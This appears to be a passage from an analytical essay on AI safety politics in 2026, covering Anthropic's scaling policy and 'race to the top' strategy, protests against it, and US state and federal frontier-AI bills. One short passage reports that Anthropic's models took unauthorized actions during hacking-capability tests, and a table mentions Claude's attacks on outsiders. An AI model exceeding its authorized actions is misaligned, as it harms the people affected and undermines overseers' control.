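Anthropic came closer to what Hubinger described in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model and, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new frontier models so that safeguards could catch up. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the company's steps as voluntary demonstrations of the legislation he wanted and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He did say Anthropic would stop if it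 came to believe AI could not be built safely. Anthropic's leaders can evidently slow down when they judge it necessary, but a scaling policy was meant to set the conditions beforehand so that the public would not have to rely on their judgment at the time.

### From company policy to law

The evaluators' prediction about law has proved more accurate. When it announced the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) credited its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and with influencing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the California and New York laws do resemble its policy, since both require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. Lawmakers would have found that requirement harder to write before any company had a framework.

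These laws also count against the strongest version of Leahy's charge, because voluntary policies did not prevent regulation. He could reply that the policies helped make the regulation mild. Legislators made companies write and disclose their plans, but let them choose most of the thresholds and did not adopt the promise to stop. One effective altruist had warned that government rules based on company policies were unlikely to be the best ones to aim for. Nobody can say whether, without the policies, lawmakers would have passed something stricter or nothing at all.

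Anthropic has since acknowledged that thresholds for individual models may not be enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October the company promised a policy framework on how fast AI research should go. Amodei's proposed legislation includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, which would remove much of the company's stated reason for giving up its 2023 promise. The usual objection to a national pause would remain, because the law would not bind developers in China.

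## Should safety advocates treat Anthropic as an ally or an opponent?

Amodei's proposed law would give people who want slower AI development some of what they ask for, but many of them no longer trust his company, Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. For most of Anthropic's history, safety researchers and policy experts were among its closest allies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how prominent people in the field broke with the company before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

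### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". In the second of his 2026 essays on pacing, he argues that the danger from AI depends largely on how developers build it. If several companies are going to build powerful AI anyway, a careful one can reduce the risk from all of them. It can publish safety techniques for competitors to adopt, show that careful practices attract staff and customers, and tell governments about dangers it has seen in its own models. Anthropic has also argued since its early years that researchers need large models to study some safety problems, because the worst ones may appear only in systems close to human ability.

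Amodei's main example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no names or numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. But competitors have copied Anthropic at least once, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted scaling policies. Even CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user, accepts in a long critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy.

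Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence over the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote, though he thinks the effect is weaker. Anthropic had taken a harder line earlier in the year, when it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Nobody seems to have measured how much influence it would lose by falling slightly behind.

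Other critics doubt that Anthropic could stop in time. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (2026), Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, says he gathered from some employees that the plan is to build the most capable AI they can still align, then use it to improve the world's position. Arnold doesn't rule out that this could work, but he thinks Anthropic underestimates how hard alignment is and overestimates its ability to find the limit of what it can align and stop there. Founders are often too optimistic, which is usually harmless because a startup that falls short can still achieve something valuable, but a company that misjudges this limit might not get another chance.

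CA23 infers from Anthropic's behavior that the company has a similar plan to use its lead for alignment research before going further. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Amodei himself says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if this is the plan, it would not allow much time for that research.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, is more worried about the company's motives, even though he thinks they are good. He writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) that people who believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then justify safety compromises they would otherwise reject. He found that the bar for any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind was disturbingly high. Hiring more altruistic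 people would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is less certain that building superintelligence more safely than others would be wrong. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to end the race. He thinks Anthropic's public communications fall well short of this, though Amodei could answer that his essays serve that purpose. Soares cites a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to a researcher who had just resigned, and said the researcher's main concern was not Anthropic. The researcher denied this almost immediately.

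### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

*The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one sign at the November protest read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". The accusation depends on whether Anthropic promised not to release models more capable than anyone else's.

The evidence that Anthropic promised not to meaningfully advance the frontier comes mostly from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood from Amodei that this was the company's policy. The writer known as Gwern spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first. Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that was also an early investor, reportedly had the same impression.

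Others understood Anthropic's position to be less strict. Evan Hubinger, who later helped draft Anthropic's first scaling policy, said that before joining he had never thought the company would refuse to advance the state of the art, only that it would think carefully about when to release models. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority for a time but never an explicit commitment.

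A reader of Anthropic's published statements could reasonably have expected it to keep holding back its models, but Anthropic had not said that it always would. In March 2023 it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude only after the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. It also said it must make every effort to avoid safety research that "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies".

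The accusation became widespread in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier. Some defenders replied that the model was not much better than GPT-4 on most tests. Another defense, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, argued that a competitor to OpenAI would slow AI down, because investors who can't tell which company will win divide their money among several. This assumes the companies compete for a limited pool of investment. Anthropic has since made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, so the pool was evidently not very limited.

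By 2026 it was clear that Anthropic pushes the frontier. A new company rule requires Anthropic to wait before using certain models for research, and it applies to every model the company trains that "advances the frontier". According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable.

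Amodei replies that the strategy has been consistent. In October 2026 he described the race to the top as a theory Anthropic had "held for many years" and said he had "learned repeatedly" that it works far better when the company is at the frontier. If he learned this along the way, Anthropic may well have changed its mind about how far ahead it should be, which is not dishonest in itself. But neither remark shows when the policy changed or whether Anthropic told the people who had relied on the earlier one.

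The evidence therefore shows that Amodei left at least two serious listeners, one of whom had invested in Anthropic, with a mistaken expectation, though it is too weak to show that the company broke a formal promise. Even if he only communicated badly, anyone Anthropic has reassured in private has good reason to ask for those reassurances in writing.

### From the September essay to the October dispute

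Anthropic began slowing down before Amodei asked the rest of the industry to. In August its models took unauthorized actions during tests of their hacking abilities, and it paused some training in response. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual job. Adler told Fortune (2026) that the changes were "a good first step", but he wanted all the leading companies to pace their work in a way that outsiders could predict and verify.

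On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Amodei later discussed Coxon's motives with Cooper. Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). It also cited its scaling policy, which by then no longer required it to stop if its competitors kept going.

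In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published five days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Some forms of the second would be legally difficult without government support, and Amodei acknowledged that the third would be hard to verify.

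The essay brought Amodei closer to the pause advocates than he had ever been, but the goodwill didn't last. In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices, and many safety advocates found it alarmingly weak. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode then published nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply.

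| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Designing its own chips; $500 billion in deals for computing power; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on faster AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for pacing |
| A scaling policy without the promise to stop; a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on internal use | Necessary flexibility |
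| A letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that blamed Claude's attacks on outsiders on a misconfigured test; the remark about second place; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei responded with his own list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money. These included supporting California's SB 53, strictly filtering biological questions, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He argued that these decisions far outweighed Calvin's examples.

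This reply works better against a charge of greed than against Calvin's criticism. The first four items on Calvin's list are about speed, and a company can give up a lot of revenue for safety and still make the race faster. Calling those items ordinary business concedes that Anthropic had been speeding up in the usual way. Still, Amodei answered a critic in detail, praised his work and admitted mistakes, which chief executives rarely do. Mowshowitz concluded that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

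### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the center's announcement expanded on the first accusation, saying that Anthropic was warning the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.

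Anthropic does both things described in the first accusation. It told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and it uses Claude to build Claude's successors. Amodei would dispute only the word "races", because he says the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI first. The second accusation is right that Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop, though the company did so publicly. Whether the third is fair depends on how one judges Anthropic's record on legislation, which includes support for state laws and a draft that would have overridden significant parts of them.

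The list of signatories is more unusual than the accusations. It includes pause advocates such as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, Maxime Fournes of PauseAI and the heads of ControlAI, along with Soares and FLI's Max Tegmark. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, also signed, though he founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. So did Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder who advocates openly available models, and Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the harms AI already causes.

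Several signatories had recently been on opposite sides of disputes within the safety movement. Mikhail Samin had accused Elmore of misleading people about the Pentagon protest. John Sherman signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, which had parted ways with him the year before. Émile Torres, who signed alongside MIRI's president, had blamed the writing of MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky for encouraging talk of force.

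Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, told the press that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" but all recognized the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance serves the greater good. They could agree on the statement partly because it makes no policy demand. "Self-serving regulation" can mean rules too weak to restrain Anthropic or rules strict enough to burden its smaller competitors, so Elmore and Verdon could both object to it. The list of signatories is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but not that they could agree on a law.

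The organizers say they chose Anthropic because, although it and its rivals are all racing, only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company. That is a reason to hold it to its word, but it doesn't show that its models are more dangerous. CA23, who opposes Anthropic's strategy, considers its models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary use. Some of the evidence against Anthropic is available because it publishes every version of its scaling policy and detailed reports on risk. If campaigners punish the company that discloses most, other companies may decide to disclose less.

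METR, Redwood Research, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI are not listed as signatories. Some groups may have agreed with the statement but feared losing access, future donations or friends at Anthropic. Others may have disagreed with it or never been asked to sign. Readers can't tell from a missing signature which explanation applies, and only the group itself could confirm that it stayed silent out of fear.

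An Anthropic spokesperson responded to the wider criticism in Nolan's article about the company's culture by saying that Anthropic had tried to show a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. The reply restates the strategy but doesn't address the complaint that commercial success now drives the company's safety decisions.

### The Ban RSI protest

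On the morning of 19 November, while Anthropic's executives celebrated at the Nasdaq in New York, protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. Nolan counted more than 100, and AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) put the number at around a hundred. The protesters wanted the government to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI), or the companies to stop it voluntarily. Coxon spoke to the crowd.

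A separate protest took place outside the Nasdaq the same day. Climate and left-wing groups, including Sunrise NYC and the city's Democratic Socialists, carried signs such as "Stop Tech Oligarchs" and "Freeze AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*). Unlike the London march in February, the San Francisco protest kept to one message, and people with other complaints about AI had a separate protest to join.

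Arnold was an unlikely recruit because he had tried for years to judge Anthropic on its merits, and he believes that Amodei has real convictions and sincerely fears the misuse of AI. He joined because he thought Anthropic was developing AI recklessly and encouraging others to do the same. He thinks OpenAI would be less committed to self-improving AI if Anthropic were less committed to it.

Arnold's other reason was that he thought Anthropic was steering lawmakers toward weak measures. He could have accepted the strategy of building a leading lab if Anthropic had used its position to argue for strong ones. He also wanted its employees to reconsider how they spend their time, writing that they would need a very strong reason to think that doing their normal jobs was better than arguing with their leaders or asking politicians for laws that would stop Anthropic and everyone else from pursuing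 RSI.

Karthik Tadepalli, who attended the protest, thought it was well organized but "*way too friendly to Anthropic*". Some signs, such as "What did METR see?", made sense only to insiders, and others appealed to Anthropic's conscience. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that this meant recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli feared that a reporter would see a family quarrel and conclude that the danger couldn't be very urgent.

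Tadepalli compared the protest with a 2022 graduate student strike he had helped organize at the University of California. Many students liked their advisers and worried about hurting them, but the organizers didn't soften their message, and the professors he spoke to understood that it wasn't personal. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because professors did not set the pay that the students were striking over, whereas Anthropic's researchers build the systems that the protesters want banned. The researchers may find it harder not to take the criticism personally.

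A report that Tadepalli quotes also offers some evidence for a friendlier approach. The journalist Jasmine Sun wrote that some Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors didn't. Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists, which suggests that some staff had been listening. Still, the protest's main demand was for a government ban, and to get one the campaigners have to persuade a public that is unfamiliar with METR.

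Elmore's critics usually say she drives away sympathetic insiders, and Tadepalli's complaint is nearly the reverse. Campaigners could address both complaints by making their case to employees in private or in essays like Arnold's, and using the public protest to explain the demand to everyone else.

### The six-week delay

Eleven days after the protest, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before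 using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects of these steps. Using its model, it estimated that the six-week delay would have a median effect of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thought this was slightly too low.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
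|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

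Two to three days is only 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. The effect is small largely because Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. The waiting periods have larger effects because they apply again with each new model. The figures for the longest wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All the estimates for waiting periods are very uncertain.

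Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose competitors are so close behind. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was describing the burden on Anthropic, while Lifland was estimating how much the delay postpones dangerous AI. Lifland's estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If better security stops someone from stealing the model, the delay could be worth far more than three days. But the estimate shows that one company can accept a substantial delay without slowing the field much, which supports both Amodei's argument for a law and the pause advocates' argument for a stricter one.

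Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and he rejects a pause. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that much would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If the negotiations fail, it wants development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

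Although these are forecasters rather than street campaigners, their first step is the same as PauseAI's. They also support Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Calvin, whose organization lobbies for ordinary regulation, publicly attacked Anthropic's record, while Arnold joined a protest against a company whose chief executive he respects. Whether someone works in policy or goes to protests is no longer a good guide to what they think of Anthropic.

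Advocates can also support Anthropic on some questions and oppose it on others. FLI's 2023 letter asked for outside audits, so a campaigner who opposed audits now because Amodei supports them would be giving up one of the movement's own demands. A campaigner who supports audits could still oppose Anthropic's next training run and ask the company to put in writing what would make it stop.

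## Where did the two sides split over legislation?

Pause advocates have supported bills that fell short of a pause, and governance groups have opposed bills that contained much of what they wanted. The two sides have disagreed more about what to concede in exchange for modest rules than about whether those rules are worth having. The biggest concession is preemption, in which a federal law stops the states from making their own rules. Anthropic has taken a position on most of these bills, endorsing some and asking legislators to soften others, and in October 2026 it circulated a draft of its own.

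### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors, which helped write and promote it, included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode Justice, now called Encode. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the computing threshold in PauseAI's proposal. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

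FLI, which had called for a pause the year before, supported California's SB 1047. After the governor vetoed it, FLI's executive director said the bill had "simply aimed to hold the largest AI companies accountable" (Aguirre, 2024, *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*). On the governance side, the Center for AI Policy's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024) called the bill "remarkably light-touch". *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) described it as the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it had no licensing regime. Two of the letter's four signatories, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had also signed FLI's pause letter.

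OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but some AI company employees supported it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported their statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill in July 2024. Legislators made many of them, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Amodei wrote about the episode again in a long post in December 2026. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, reports that he had expected a veto unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral. He therefore sketched several alternative structures for it, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of the letter requesting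 amendments, and later called the governor.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when a smaller model in a risky setting could be just as dangerous. The amendments had weakened the bill without winning his signature. A pause advocate could reasonably conclude that softening a bill achieves very little, though the stronger version seems unlikely to have done better with the same governor. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener argued that the debate had at least forced the major labs to "get specific" about the protections they could offer.

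### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended a law based mainly on transparency. Wiener built SB 53 around that recommendation. Encode sponsored the bill, Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The table shows how much of SB 1047 survived in the new law.

| Duty | SB 1047, early version | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
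|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Take reasonable care | Follow the company's own published plan |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A board to update the rules on coverage and audits | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Checks on compliance | Annual certificate, under penalty of perjury | Annual outside audit from 2026 | No outside audit |
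| Shutdown capability | Required | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Legislators dropped some of the early provisions because opponents made them sound harsher than they were. Under the early bill, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most requirements for a model if it could rule out dangerous capabilities. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a group of mostly free-market organizations argued that this would require developers "to guarantee that their models cannot be misused". But a developer without the exemption could still train the model under a safety plan. After legislators dropped the exemption, many of the same opponents still asked for a veto. R Street Institute's *Coalition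 Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* even complained that legislators had cut CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, to "a mere feasibility study".

The most important difference between the two bills was the safety standard. SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a company's precautions were inadequate. SB 53 instead fines a company up to $1 million if it breaks its own safety plan, which the company writes and can revise as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training, and nothing in the law prevented it from doing so.

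SB 53 requires the largest developers to give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, a duty that has become more valuable since 2025. A company that automates its own research can create a danger long before it releases anything, and rules that apply only at release would not cover it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators started with a stronger bill. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, with support from Encode, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. It required safety plans and incident reports, and barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

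Jack Clark of Anthropic thought the bill was too broad and worried that large fines for technical violations would endanger smaller companies. The sponsors answered that the bill applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million on training.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created a small oversight office. Anthropic welcomed the result and urged Congress to build on it.

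In both states, the governor's objections changed a duty to avoid causing a disaster into a duty to publish plans for avoiding one. Governance groups could accept this because published plans give auditors, journalists and later legislators information they can use. Leicht, who wants transparency first and audits second, wrote in 2026 that the first stage "is going pretty well". Pause advocates are more likely to notice that neither governor accepted a law that would let anyone stop a model.

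### The preemption fights

The two sides worked together most closely to protect state laws. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz and House Republicans tried to use the federal budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. FLI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the plan, along with unions, child safety groups and many state officials from both parties. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

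That vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after a compromise collapsed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes preemption, warned that the plan failed because of how its drafters fitted it to the Senate's budget rules, "not because almost all U.S. senators oppose a ban on state AI laws". Cruz soon promised to try again.

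Republicans tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, but dropped the idea. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said that the public wanted safeguards and "not a rules-free zone for Big Tech". On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress.

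In June 2026, the coalition against preemption faced a harder choice when the next proposal included safety rules that many coalition members wanted.

### The data-center moratorium

Before that, on 25 March 2026, two of the most prominent politicians on the American left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, announced a bill much closer to a pause, which would stop the construction of AI data centers. Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The Associated Press more accurately described it as a pause on new data centers to protect workers, consumers and the environment (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

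The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it leaves undefined, and any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power per server rack. The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly lifted it, required federal approval of AI products before release, and gave workers a share of the gains from AI. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centers created union jobs and did not raise electricity bills, harm the environment, take subsidies or go ahead without local consent.

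The bill doesn't limit training. A company could move its existing chips from serving customers to training a larger model, and it could keep finding better algorithms. In Anthropic's example of a ninefold improvement in a normal year, freezing computing power completely would still leave a threefold improvement from better algorithms. Progress would slow a lot, perhaps even more than this example suggests because researchers need chips for experiments, but it would not stop.

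The conditions for lifting the moratorium also do not match what pause advocates ask for. Construction would have to wait for a law on union jobs even if researchers had proved that they could make superintelligence safe. Once Congress met every condition, construction could resume without a solution to the alignment problem, because approval before release would not cover a model that a company used only internally.

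The bill's findings quote FLI's 2023 letter at length, along with FLI's call for a prohibition on superintelligence. They also cite Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had said they would support slowing down or pausing if others did too. The bill drops that condition and would instead ban exports of chips for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to ones that Congress had not yet passed. At first, the ban would probably apply to every country, including close allies.

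Leicht reports that the moderate Democrats Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill within hours, between them calling it "idiocy" and "China First". Those objections are about economics and national security, so they give little indication of how either senator would respond to a narrower bill on dangerous training.

The bill also divided supporters of a pause. ControlAI opposes domestic bans on data centers, and PauseAI had said that year that it wanted a treaty, not a unilateral pause. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and neither chamber has passed the bill. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September is much closer to the pause advocates' own demand.

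### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have set federal rules for the largest developers and, for three years, overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that states could still regulate how people use AI. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's new SB 315.

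State lawmakers feared that Congress was about to take away their powers again, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a coalition letter published by Check My Ads, called the ban on state regulation the core of the proposal ("The rest is wrapping") and argued that Congress could pass the useful parts at any time.

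The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said it "should not be passed" in its current form. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. It recommended against a draft that offered much of what it had asked for, which is not how one would expect a captured group to behave.

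The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as a set of duties that increase with the size of the developer. The largest companies would publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. The bill, which had Republican sponsors, thus revived the outside audits that California had dropped in 2025.

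Trahan's office gathered reactions to the bill in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. LawAI's Charlie Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it was meaningfully better than the June draft, and Leicht called it "actually worth going for". AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. None of the groups quoted campaigns mainly for a pause. Their absence is weak evidence that pause groups opposed the bill, because a congressional office collects praise from people likely to impress other members of Congress.

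The revision is the best example of what governance groups say they can achieve. They criticized a flawed draft in detail, and its sponsors changed it within two months. Despite the praise, the bill did not get a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the House's AI bills had reached the floor.

### The Senate's proposals

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the AI Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them, and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI discussed this bill and the FRONTIER Act in Fortune (2026), and argued that without a federal framework, developers lack clear legal obligations and agencies lack formal direction.

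By September 2026, Senate negotiators had another draft bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care resembles one in SB 1047, the state bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier. Senators were now offering it as part of a deal to override state laws.

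### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill on 16 October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would require outside evaluations, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves, and no agency could ever set standards for them. Bullock expected the evaluators to compete by offering companies "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

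The rules for stopping a dangerous model caused the most anger. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could act only against an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to go to federal court, where the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said that the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

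The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. A bill that creates a new federal power can still leave the public less protected if that power is hard to use and the bill removes easier ones.

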